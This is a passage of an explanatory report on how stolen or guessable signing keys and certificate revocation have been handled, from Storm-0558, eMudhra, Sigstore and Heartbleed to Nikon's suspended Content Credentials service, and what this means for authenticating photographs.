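In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US inquiry, links the group to the Chinese government.

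The key signed login tokens, which are short statements that a user has already proved who they are. Mail servers accept a valid token in place of a password, so anyone with the key could open other people's mailboxes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts only, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens made the key work for business and government mailboxes too.

Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier. It planned to do so in March 2021 but postponed it. Staff had rotated consumer keys by hand, but they stopped entirely in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. No automated system alerted them to the age of the active keys.

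The earliest access investigators could find was on 15 May 2023, but the intrusion may have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The US State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June. The next day, a rule its security team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", produced further alerts from a log of mailbox access. Customers without a premium licence could not have set up the same alert, because Microsoft did not supply them with that log.

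Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected a device. On 26 June, it realised that the tokens carried a valid Microsoft signature but had not come from its login system. According to the Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, oddly two days before that discovery. Microsoft also cleared stored credentials derived from the key. Storm-0558 turned to phishing almost immediately, which is fairly strong evidence that its forged tokens had stopped working.

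Blocking the key could not recover what the group had already taken, including about 60,000 State Department emails. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and notifying them took weeks.

Nobody has established how or when the group got the key. Microsoft developed 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider at the key's creation to a secret quantum computer. In September 2023, it announced that the most probable source was a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. By November, it had told the Board it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the public statement until March 2024. It also suspects a connection to Storm-0558's 2021 intrusion into its corporate network, but has no specific evidence of one. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

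The missing date did little harm for login tokens, because Microsoft could reject everything the old key had signed and users who lost a genuine token could log in again. A news agency that lost a key in the same way would have no defensible revocation date. Only 2016 would be completely safe, but it would invalidate seven years of genuine photographs. A 2021 date would keep most of the earlier photographs valid, but it would depend on a theory that Microsoft has not been able to prove.

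### eMudhra (2026)

CAs usually reserve their most important key, the root, for certifying a handful of intermediate keys, which then sign customers' certificates. On 17 October 2026, a researcher known as Wayne reported that the keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to the CA eMudhra were compromised. Six were for issuing website certificates and two were for code signing, which tells a computer who published a program.

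Helme (2026) explains in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that no one needed to steal eMudhra's keys, because they had been guessable since the company created them in April 2025. The certificates looked normal and passed every structural check. Anyone could have obtained the keys during the following year and a half, and there is no way to know whether somebody did.

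Wayne proved he had the eight keys without publishing them. He signed the message "We have a problem here" with each one and sent the signatures to the companies that run the main trust stores. The report arrived at 20:06 UTC, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla's public announcement. Mozilla had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, using a central list that reaches users without an update or a restart. Chrome blocked them that evening too. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), Jackson's website about the incident.

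The browser makers had an easier decision than they did with DigiNotar. No website certificate from these intermediates had ever appeared in the certificate transparency logs, so there were apparently no legitimate websites to cut off.

Those logs are public records of the certificates that CAs issue. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require website certificates to be in them. A thief with a CA's key can still forge a certificate, but these browsers will reject it unless it is logged, and once it is logged, the real website's owner can find it. Because the logs contained nothing from the eMudhra intermediates, Chrome's developers could conclude that no forged website certificate would have passed the browser's default checks.

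That reassurance applies only to software that requires logging. It doesn't apply to the two code-signing keys, because the browsers' rule covers website certificates. A media-signing CA is more like a code-signing CA in this respect. A public log of media-signing certificates could help a news agency spot one issued falsely in its name, but it would not reveal that someone had copied the agency's own key, because the thief could keep using the genuine certificate.

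Much of the software that stayed exposed runs outside a browser. Helme lists the download tool curl, the programming languages Python, Go and Java, and many package managers, which install other software. By default, most such programs trust a file of CA certificates on the computer's disk and check neither revocation nor the transparency logs. eMudhra and Sectigo, a second CA that had vouched for the same eight keys, both revoked the certificates, but this had no effect on programs that don't check revocation.

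Their developers had to distribute new versions instead. Go's developers added a block list on 20 October, in a release that Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026) describes as urgent. Jackson's table of patched software also includes Ubuntu and several widely used code packages. Fixes for Node.js and the PHP tool Composer were still pending. Programs on the same Mac could differ on whether to trust a certificate, because Apple had blocked the certificates in macOS, but the copy of curl supplied with macOS used its own unrevised list and did not check revocation.

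Mozilla also removed the eMudhra root from its shared trust store on 20 October, to protect other products that copy the store but not Firefox's block list. Jackson warned that those products would be unable to reach some servers until the servers obtained new certificates. Software that trusted Sectigo's root would still accept the eight intermediates, which made a complete removal harder. Jackson's workarounds for Linux disable both roots, and he advises ordinary users against them.

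Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public compliance case about the incident, was still open on 23 October and refers readers to an earlier case. In May 2025, eMudhra had published revocation lists with invalid signatures because of an incorrect key configuration. Sectigo sent a warning on 3 June, but according to Mozilla's record of that case, the email was quarantined, and eMudhra did not acknowledge the problem until a second warning two days later. Nobody has shown that the two faults had the same cause, but the earlier case shows that a CA can lose days before anyone there reads a report.

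If a CA on C2PA's trust list made the same mistake, the key would never have been secret, so no signature that depended on it would be good evidence of origin, however early its time-stamp. Choosing a revocation date would be easy, but the date would have to be early enough to invalidate all of those signatures.

### Sigstore (2026)

Short-lived certificates are supposed to limit this sort of damage. Sigstore, a free service that developers use to sign open-source software, issues certificates that last about ten minutes. The developer logs in, creates a key, signs a program and discards the key. People may check the signature months later, so they need a trusted timestamp or an entry in Sigstore's public log to show that the developer signed the program within those ten minutes.

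*No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that defeated the time limit. An attacker who stole a single login token could obtain one certificate and use it indefinitely to forge signatures that verifiers would accept. Chainguard found the flaw with an automated tool that uses AI models to probe running programs. It attributes the flaw to two parts of the system that were each sound alone but unsafe together.

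Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for three programming languages the same day. They kept the advisory private until 3 December, which gave users eleven days to update before attackers could read about it. Revocation was of little use because the certificates involved had already expired, so anyone still running an old verifier remained exposed.

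Content Credentials combine certificates and time-stamps in a similar way to Sigstore, and the Pixel 10 also uses each key only once. Nothing suggests that C2PA verifiers had Sigstore's flaw. But the flaw is a reason to test the whole chain of checks together, since a short-lived certificate loses its benefit if verifiers can be made to accept a false signing time.

### How photographs differ from web connections

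A browser checks whether a certificate can be trusted at the time of the connection. Hardly anyone needs to check the signatures again afterward, so a browser maker can reject everything a failed certificate authority ever signed, and honest websites can get new certificates elsewhere. Someone checking a photograph ten years after it was taken needs to know whether the certificate deserved trust on the day the camera used it, and the photographer can't go back to that day to sign the picture with a better key.

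Revoking a certificate late is still worthwhile for photographs, as long as verifiers look up the certificate's current status, because people can check a photograph again. A reader deceived by a forged photograph in April can recheck it in July, and a historian can do so decades later. By contrast, a revocation in September 2011 did not protect an Iranian user who had given a password to a false Google page that August.

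It is also easier to forge a photograph without being noticed. The attackers in Iran had to redirect their victims' traffic, most likely by planting false entries in the servers that translate website names into network addresses. A forger with a camera's signing key only has to publish a file. The forgery need not involve the key owner's systems, so it may leave no record like the mailbox log that alerted the State Department. OCSP queries might reveal that people were viewing pictures signed with a suspicious certificate, but C2PA lets verifiers skip these queries. In many cases, the first person to report the forgery would probably be someone who knew that the scene was false.

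Mozilla could respond to eMudhra in under three hours because it controls both the block list and the browser that uses it. No single supplier has that control over Content Credentials. Photo viewers, newsroom tools and websites each do their own checks, and a tool that never checks for revocation is in much the same position as curl was in October 2026.

### When the algorithm itself is weak

Replacing a stolen key works only if the signature algorithm is sound. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics and have therefore always existed. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST.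 Post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist quantum computers, which could in principle calculate the private signing keys of today's common algorithms from the public keys.

The companies did not name the affected algorithms or say how severe the weaknesses are. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

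Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect Content Credentials. The advice to adopt post-quantum standards suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key algorithms, which include RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification permits only those two types. A camera that signed with a post-quantum algorithm would not produce a valid manifest under that version, so a manufacturer can't solve the problem alone and still comply with the standard.

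If attackers had a practical way to calculate private signing keys from public keys, every signer using the affected algorithm would be exposed at once. The attackers wouldn't need to break into any systems, because every manifest contains its signer's public key in the certificate. They could also calculate a certificate authority's private key and issue certificates in any name.

Time-stamps might not preserve trust in the older photographs. If a time-stamping service used the same algorithm, the attacker could calculate its key too and date a new forgery to 2026.

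Weaknesses in algorithms vary greatly in severity, and many never become practical attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two results that the company's researchers had obtained with an AI model. One was a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The other significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Neither affected systems in use. But the HAWK attack took only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone could confirm it by running the code, which recovers keys and signs chosen messages, as Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out.

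The label "post-quantum" therefore does not guarantee security. HAWK was a candidate, whereas the December statement recommends the finished NIST standards, which have survived more scrutiny. Still, a signing system needs a way to change algorithms again later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, draws the same conclusion from the US National Security Agency's advice of 2 December, and treats the ability to switch algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one of them.

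Switching is hardest for hardware. The NSA warned operators of national security systems that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A camera whose security chip can make only elliptic-curve signatures would have the same problem, and photographers may keep a camera for a decade. Apple, Google and OpenAI, which all sign images, are among the eight companies that supported a faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The two-sentence statement contains no commitments about cameras or media files.

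Archives could obtain a post-quantum time-stamp now, without waiting for new cameras, for each signed photograph they hold, including its manifest and existing time-stamp. C2PA verifiers might ignore the addition, but an editor or a court could use it as evidence that the signed file existed before anyone could forge the older signature. The archive would have to add the time-stamp before the old algorithm fails, because one added afterwards would not rule out a forgery.

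## Measurements of how well certificate revocation works

Browser makers handled DigiNotar and eMudhra as emergencies, but most compromised keys get less attention. For revocation to work, the key's owner has to request it, the CA has to publish it with a sensible revocation date, and the verifier has to look it up. Any of the three can fail to do this without the others noticing. Since 2014, several research groups have scanned websites and collected signed programs to measure how often this happens.

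### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software that many websites used. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a vulnerable server's memory, which sometimes contained the site's private key. OpenSSL kept no record of these requests, so owners couldn't tell whether anyone had taken their key. When the bug became public on 7 April 2014, the safe course was to update the software, get a certificate for a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

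This gave researchers a rare chance to compare what certificate owners did with what they should have done. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, published that November by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, used roughly weekly scans of the whole internet to follow 628,692 certificates belonging to the million most popular sites. The researchers inferred from each server's behaviour whether it had ever run a vulnerable version of OpenSSL. Their method recognised 98.1% of a group of servers that another team had already confirmed as vulnerable.

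Researchers found 107,712 certificates on servers that were or had been vulnerable to Heartbleed. Three weeks after the bug was announced, owners had replaced only 26.7% of these certificates and revoked fewer than 13%. Owners had not revoked 60% of the 36,781 certificates they apparently replaced because of Heartbleed, so anyone who had copied the old key could still impersonate the site. And 4.1% of the replacements used the same key as before, so they gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

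Certificate authorities were technically able to revoke certificates faster. About 95% of them had signed a new revocation list within the previous day, but revocations fell every weekend, which suggests that people caused the delays. A fifth of the certificates that owners had replaced but not revoked would stay valid for at least two more years.

Nobody knows how many of these keys were stolen, and some owners may have thought the risk was small. Still, revoking a website's old certificate has almost no downside once the new one is working. A news agency that revokes its signing certificate may invalidate photographs it has already published, so it has a stronger reason to delay than a website owner does.

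### Which browsers checked

Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, tested whether browsers detect revoked certificates. They created their own CA, made each browser trust it, and set up 244 test cases in which a certificate was revoked or its status was unavailable. They ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The table shows how browsers treated an ordinary website's own certificate.

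| Browser | Looked up the certificate's status? | If no answer came |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | Rejected the site |
| Safari 6 to 8 | Yes | Usually accepted it |
| Opera 31 | Yes | Usually accepted it |
| Firefox 40 | Only through OCSP | Accepted it |
| Chrome 44 | No | Not applicable |
| Phone browsers from Apple, Google and Microsoft | No | Not applicable |

Chrome did check the revocation status of the more expensive "extended validation" certificates, for which CAs verify the owner's identity more thoroughly. No phone browser in the test checked the status of any certificate. The two Android browsers requested a recent OCSP response from websites but ignored it, even when it listed the certificate as revoked.

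Accepting a certificate when its status is unavailable is called soft-fail. Browser makers chose it because otherwise a fault at one CA could block every website that CA had certified, and users would blame the browser. But someone impersonating a website often controls part of the victim's connection, such as a café's wireless network, and can also block the status query. Soft-fail checks therefore tend to fail against the attackers they are meant to stop, and some browser developers concluded that live checks added no security.

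Checking also delayed page loads because the browser had to wait for an OCSP answer, which was usually smaller than a kilobyte and often arrived within a quarter of a second. Revocation lists avoided OCSP's privacy problem but could be very large. The median certificate's list was 51 kB. The largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB and named more than 2.6 million certificates.

Websites could solve much of this by fetching their own OCSP response and sending it to visitors, which is called stapling. C2PA's practice of storing a response in the manifest is similar. But in 2015, about 3% of certificates were used only on servers that supported stapling. Google instead sent Chrome a list of selected revocations, limited to 250 kB. Liu and colleagues found that it covered 0.35% of the 11.5 million revocations they knew of.

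### Malware with valid signatures

Signed software is a better guide to signed media than websites are. People may install a Windows program years after its publisher signed it and, as with photographs, a trusted time-stamp can keep the signature valid after the certificate expires. This also benefits people who write malware (malicious software), who steal signing keys or obtain certificates by deception because a valid signature helps a program get past some of a computer's defences.

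*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) studied each stage of revocation using 145,582 code-signing certificates, most of them from the security company Symantec. No public register of these certificates existed, so the sample may not be representative.

They first estimated how many misused certificates nobody had found, using a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Here the two catches were the malware-signing certificates in Symantec's data and those in data from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. If the catches contain n₁ and n₂ certificates and share p of them, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / p. For example, catches of 100 and 80 with 20 in common would give an estimate of 400, of which the two sources together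 contain only 160.

In the real data, the weekly estimates ranged from 1,004 to 1,786 certificates that had signed malware but were not yet revoked. On average, the estimates were 2.74 times the number that the two sources had seen between them. Kim and colleagues treat these figures as minimums because security companies share samples with one another, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

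CAs were slow to revoke even the certificates that researchers knew about. A revocation list gives the date from which a revocation applies, but not the day the CA published it, so the team downloaded 215 lists every day from April to September 2017 to see when new entries appeared. For 254 certificates, they could compare that day with the first detection of malware signed with the certificate. The median delay was 38 days, but a minority of very slow cases, the longest of which took 1,553 days, raised the average to 171.4 days. Industry rules required CAs to revoke within seven days of an alert, unless the owner gave a reasonable cause for delay.

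Some of that delay may not have been the CAs' fault, since an antivirus company can detect a malicious file without telling the CA. But the figures leave out certificates that CAs did not revoke during the study. The slides for *The Broken Shield* cite earlier work in which CAs had not revoked two-thirds of the compromised certificates.

### How often CAs chose the wrong date

A CA that revokes a code-signing certificate can choose the date from which the revocation applies, like the news agency's CA in the earlier example. Kim and colleagues call a revocation hard if it applies from the day the CA issued the certificate, and soft if it applies from a later date, so that files with earlier time-stamps stay valid. CAs had revoked 5,410 of the certificates in the sample, and 82.8% of those revocations were soft.

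The team then looked for soft revocations dated too late. They looked up 12.35 million signed files on VirusTotal and obtained signing details for 4.73 million. Those files led to 45,613 certificates, of which CAs had revoked 1,022, including 891 softly. For 45 of the 891, or 5.1%, the revocation date fell after the signing date of a known malicious file. As a result, 250 pieces of malware still had valid signatures. The errors ranged from one to 1,019 days. A summary table in the same paper gives higher figures, 62 certificates and 402 pieces of malware, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

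Both sets of figures are probably too low. The team could recognise a wrong date only if it had a malicious file signed before that date, and it had signing details for just 38% of the files. Undiscovered malware could also mean that more of the dates were wrong.

For 132 of the larger group of 5,410 revocations, CAs chose a revocation date after the certificate's expiry. Those revocations had no effect on properly time-stamped files, because they all dated from before the certificate expired.

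The study did not measure the opposite error, setting a revocation date so early that it invalidates honest programs. The share of hard revocations, 17.2%, does not measure this error either, because many certificates belonged to criminals from the start and hard revocation of those harmed no one else. Kim and colleagues cite research in which about 60% of compromised certificates had signed malware within a month of being issued. A hard revocation of an established news agency's certificate would invalidate far more honest work.

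CAs would probably find it harder to date the theft of a media-signing key than that of a code-signing key. Antivirus companies collect huge numbers of programs and record when each one first appeared. Malware can also be detected by its behavior, whereas a forged photograph does nothing suspicious when opened. If CAs chose the wrong date for at least one in twenty soft revocations despite this evidence, the error rate for media-signing keys could easily be higher.

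### Revocations that never reached the computer

Many correctly dated revocations also had no effect. Windows 7 and 10, the versions in the study, used soft-fail, so they trusted a signed program if they couldn't check whether its certificate was revoked. In the sample, 788 certificates contained no address for either a revocation list or an OCSP server. Thirteen revocation lists were never available during the study, and the researchers could not reach 15 OCSP servers. AOL, for example, had once been a CA but no longer maintained its servers. One reseller had stopped selling certificates and let the revocation list's domain name lapse, so anyone could buy the domain.

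Servers that did respond could give the wrong status. For 19 certificates, the CA's revocation list showed "revoked" while its OCSP server returned "good". Windows queried the OCSP server first and did not check the list after a "good" response, so it accepted programs that most antivirus companies classed as malware.

Code-signing CAs are supposed to keep revocation records indefinitely, because signatures on time-stamped programs can remain valid after the certificates expire. But Kim and colleagues saw 278 revoked certificates disappear from 18 revocation lists. One CA admitted that its system had been deleting entries when certificates expired, and fixed this after the researchers contacted it.

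CAs normally delete old revocation records for website certificates, since they only have to keep a certificate's status until it expires. For *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021), Korzhitskii and Carlsson checked 49 million website certificates that were due to expire in March 2020. They kept checking the 1.08 million revoked ones, usually every 12 hours, for 100 days. Let's Encrypt, a free CA that had issued about three-quarters of the certificates, stopped reporting each of its revocations within three days of the certificate's expiry. Only about 11% of the other CAs' revoked certificates were reported as revoked throughout the 100 days.

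More worryingly, 589 certificates from 13 CAs changed from "revoked" to "good". A browser would still reject them because they had expired, but a photo viewer might accept a forgery if it found a time-stamp from before the expiry date and relied on the "good" status. CAs that certify cameras therefore need to keep revocation records for much longer than website CAs, and someone else has to take over the records if a CA closes.

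### The web gives up live checks

Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of who had asked about which website, but it could have kept them by accident, or a government could have forced it to collect them. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak earlier that year. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, had already made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory, according to heise's *Schedule published*.

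Returning to lists was practical because Mozilla had found a way to compress them for Firefox. Mozilla's *CRLite*, an August 2025 article about the system of that name, describes how desktop versions of Firefox now download a compact record of every revoked certificate in the certificate transparency logs. The record uses filters, compressed tables that test whether an item belongs to a set. A simple filter catches every revoked certificate but sometimes matches a good one by mistake. The logs also list the good certificates, so Mozilla can find these mistakes in advance and correct them in a second layer.

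A Firefox user downloads about 300 kB of CRLite data a day on average, while the roughly 3,000 original revocation lists total 300 MB. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and checks certificates on the user's own computer, so no CA learns which sites the user visits. OCSP queries had delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds. As CRLite took over 80% of revocation checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla planned to switch off OCSP for ordinary website certificates in Firefox 142.

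Chrome's list was still selective, containing about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%, and taking up 600 kB. Mozilla argues that a browser can't safely leave any out, because about half of all revocations include no reason and some owners may prefer not to admit they lost a key.

The other change is that certificates expire sooner. A CA/Browser Forum ballot (2025) reduces the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 47 in three stages. The limit falls to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days on 15 March 2027, and 47 days on 15 March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). The first reduction took effect on schedule, according to DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*.

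Let's Encrypt already issues most of its certificates for 90 days and offers six-day certificates to anyone. It plans to limit certificates to 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Under these limits, a website key stolen through a bug like Heartbleed would be useful for weeks or months instead of years, even if its owner did nothing.

### Which remedies suit photographs

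Short certificate lifetimes protect photographs less, because a forgery that a thief signs and time-stamps on the certificate's last day can remain valid as long as a genuine picture from that day.

Short-lived certificates can still make it easier to recover from a key theft, as the Pixel 10's single-use ones do. If the news agency had used a new key every week, a hard revocation would have invalidated only a week of its genuine pictures. This works only if the agency changes the key each time and the thief can't steal the next one. Zhang and colleagues found that, before Heartbleed, up to half of replacement website certificates reused the old key. Frequent expiry is also awkward for photographers who work offline, because they have to obtain a time-stamp before the certificate expires.

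Revocation lists that ship with the software are a better fit. A photo viewer could check them offline without revealing what anyone was looking at, even after a CA had shut down its servers. The web's experience supports Golaszewski and colleagues' objection to C2PA's reliance on OCSP.

Firefox's system would need some changes, however. It only has to show whether a certificate is revoked now, while a photo viewer also needs the date the revocation took effect. The viewer could check a small filter first and look up the date only in the rare case of a match. The system would also have to keep entries for expired certificates, so its data would grow every year. Mozilla's compression also depends on public logs of all certificates, which would be hard to arrange for single-use certificates like the Pixel 10's.

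Live checks may deserve wider use for photographs than they get on the web. Someone who posts a forged picture usually doesn't control the connection between a newsroom and a CA, so they can't block the query as the operator of a false website might. A newsroom could also hold a picture until the answer arrived, while few people would wait that long for a web page. But the server may not exist in twenty years. An archive could reduce that risk by saving the CA's signed revocation lists at intervals, continuing well after each photograph was taken, because thefts often come to light late.

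None of these measures can separate genuine April pictures from forged ones if the thief and the agency used the same key. Kim and colleagues propose a public log in which software publishers record the hash of every program they sign, so that CAs can see when a key was first misused and choose better revocation dates. A news agency could also use such a log after a theft to show which April pictures were its own, provided that the thief could not add entries. The log would contain only hashes, but anyone reading it could see when and how often the agency signed something. A large agency might accept this exposure, but it could put a photographer working in secret at risk.

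## Cameras that signed images they had not taken

Canon and Nikon sold systems for authenticating photographs long before C2PA existed, and in 2010 and 2011 a security company said it had copied signing keys from both makers' cameras. In the failures of 2025 and 2026, devices signed false pictures without anyone having copied a key.

### Copied keys at Canon and Nikon

Canon's Original Data Security system had the camera attach authentication data to a picture, and a separate verification kit could later check whether the picture was original. In October 2007, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency published a security certification report for the system, covering Canon's EOS-1D Mark III camera, two programs and a security card (IPA, 2007).

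On 30 November 2010, the Moscow company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the signing key from a Canon camera. According to its *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010), anyone with the key could sign any digital image, and Canon's system would accept it as an original. ElcomSoft demonstrated this by signing a set of altered pictures. It said the flaw affected every Canon camera with the signing feature made up to then, which would include the certified model, and called the whole system useless.

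On 28 April 2011, ElcomSoft reported a similar result for Nikon. *Nikon Image Authentication System* (2011) describes how the company extracted a key from a digital camera and produced forged pictures that passed Nikon's own checking software. ElcomSoft blamed the way the camera handled its key. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Discover Vulnerability in Canon’s Original Data Security Kit*, ElcomSoft makes password-cracking tools, so it stood to gain from the publicity. But it also published its Nikon forgeries, which anyone who owned Nikon's software could test.

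The makers' response is much less well documented than the attacks. *Nikon's Image Authentication Insecure* (silanea, 2011), a post on the technology site Slashdot, noted that Nikon had not yet made a statement, and that the feature was expensive and marketed mostly to law enforcement. Imaging Resource (2011), a camera review site, promised to report any new information on either case. It is unclear how long the two companies kept selling the products, or what they told police forces that had relied on them. By 2025 Nikon had moved to C2PA, with a service it presented as new.

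ElcomSoft's announcement showed that someone could extract Canon's key by November 2010, but somebody else might have done so earlier and kept quiet. A court could therefore no longer treat the signature on a photograph from 2009 as strong evidence, even if the photograph was genuine.

In *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2011) recalls a paper he co-wrote fifteen years earlier, which proposed using a hash chain to cope better with a stolen key. Each record in a hash chain contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can insert a record in the middle without changing all the later ones. Suppose a camera chained its pictures this way and its owner regularly deposited the latest hash with somebody else. A thief who copied the key could still sign new pictures, but could not add them to the part of the chain that the deposits already covered.

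For the news agency with the stolen key, such a chain would serve much the same purpose as a public log of hashes. It would also reduce privacy, because it links all the pictures from one camera.

### Nine days of the Nikon Authenticity Service

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware 2.00 for its Z6III camera and launched the Nikon Authenticity Service. The service followed the C2PA standard and was meant mainly for media organisations and others whose work requires a high level of trust. Photographers who had registered with Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, could request a certificate and load it onto the camera. Nikon said this would let them prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera. The service was still in beta, although any registered owner in a supported country could apply.

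About a week later Adam Horshack, a photographer who posts on the forums of the camera site DPReview, showed that the Nikon Z6 III would sign a picture built from a file it had not authenticated. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reports that his first example consisted of the words "Hacked by Horshack!" and that the Content Authenticity Initiative's online verification tool accepted it. Horshack had not broken the camera's cryptography. He said the case demonstrated the danger of "soft targets" elsewhere in a signing system.

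According to Nikon's launch notes, the camera does not embed provenance information in pictures edited in the camera, so Nikon had considered which functions could make a signature misleading, but it apparently missed one. PetaPixel suggested that Nikon could have the camera reject unauthenticated files when that function is used, or leave the resulting pictures unsigned.

Nikon's Authenticity Service ran for nine days before the company suspended it. Nikon first told PetaPixel that it was investigating. It confirmed the fault on 4 September and had suspended the service by the next day, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

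Later that month, Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed image was a direct digital copy of the AI picture, not a photograph of a screen. Horshack had argued publicly that Nikon would probably have to revoke the certificates it had already issued, because forgeries would otherwise keep passing verification even after a fix.

Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces an email in which Nikon told registered users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. Nikon also told them that the credentials on their existing pictures "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

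This was the hard revocation that code-signing CAs tend to avoid, but here it was probably right. The flaw had been in the firmware since the first day, so no earlier signature was safe, and a time-stamp could not have separated good pictures from bad ones. The revocation also did less harm than it would have in most cases, because it affected only owners who had signed up for a beta service, and most of them had been using it for a few days.

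### What cameras and verifiers went on accepting

The suspension stopped Nikon from putting certificates on more cameras. Cameras that already had one continued to sign pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon Imaging Cloud, which deleted the certificate, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*. A forger could therefore keep signing by staying offline, while an honest photographer who synchronised the camera as usual lost the ability to sign. A firmware fix would have the same limitation because Nikon's automatic updates also depend on that connection.

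PetaPixel reports that the usual C2PA software could check for revocation but did not do so by default. When Horshack tested his forged pictures, they passed with the default settings and failed when he forced the check. Nikon had no control over those defaults. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used C2PA program, to make the check automatic.

Accounts differ on what happened to genuine photographs. According to heise online's *Photo news*, Nikon switched off signature checking in its own online systems for all its cameras, not just the Z6III, while other sites went on accepting the forgeries. The column also says C2PA probably has no way to recall certificates globally. The specification does provide for revocation, though, and both PetaPixel and another heise online article, *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, report that the tools could check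 for revoked certificates but normally didn't.

Put together, the reports give three possible outcomes for a photograph that a Z6III signed before the suspension:

| Where someone checked it | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nikon's own online system | No verdict, because Nikon had switched off checking |
| Public tools with default settings | Accepted |
| Public tools with a forced revocation check | Rejected |

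The last two rows come from tests on Horshack's forgeries. Genuine photographs should have had the same results, because Nikon withdrew their certificates too. So even after Nikon emailed a photographer that a picture's credentials were worthless, the picture could still pass on a public site. No setting would have accepted the photographer's picture and rejected the forged picture of a pug.

It is unclear when the revocation took effect. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation of the Nikon certificate in their test to November 2025, about two months after the email, but Horshack's pictures had already failed a forced check in September. Nikon may have revoked the certificates in stages, or the forced check may have rejected his pictures for some other reason. Either way, the test by Golaszewski and colleagues suggests that the problem Horshack complained about continued after the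 emergency.

Opinions of Nikon's conduct also varied. Horshack told PetaPixel that the company had done everything it could to fix the flaw quickly and comprehensively. The heise column was more critical of the firmware, but suggested that few fakes had resulted because hardly anyone was using Content Credentials yet. It proposed that members of the Content Authenticity Initiative, who are often competitors, test each other's new firmware for such gaps, even if this delayed launches. That seems sensible, since one forum user with two cameras found this gap within about a week.

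Nikon promised to announce on its cloud website when the service resumed. The service was still off on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), although Nikon was preparing to add photo storage and sharing to the same cloud platform. There was still no sign of a restart when Nikon released version 2.01 of the camera's firmware on 14 October, more than thirteen months after the suspension. The changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) include focus limits for eight lenses and fixes to burst photography, but nothing about authenticity.

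It is hard to tell from outside why this has taken so long. Refusing to sign one kind of picture looks like a modest change, and both PetaPixel and Horshack suggested it at the start. Nikon may be reviewing every other way a file can reach the signing software, which would be a much bigger job. It may also see little point in issuing new certificates while many verifiers ignore the revocation of the old ones.

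### Two findings about phones in 2026

A year after the Nikon case, David Buchanan, an independent security researcher, reported in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026) that Google's Pixel Camera app could be made to sign images that the phone's camera had not taken. Lynch and Hanna had announced the previous September that the app had C2PA's highest assurance level, and Buchanan chose it because he wanted to test the strongest implementation.

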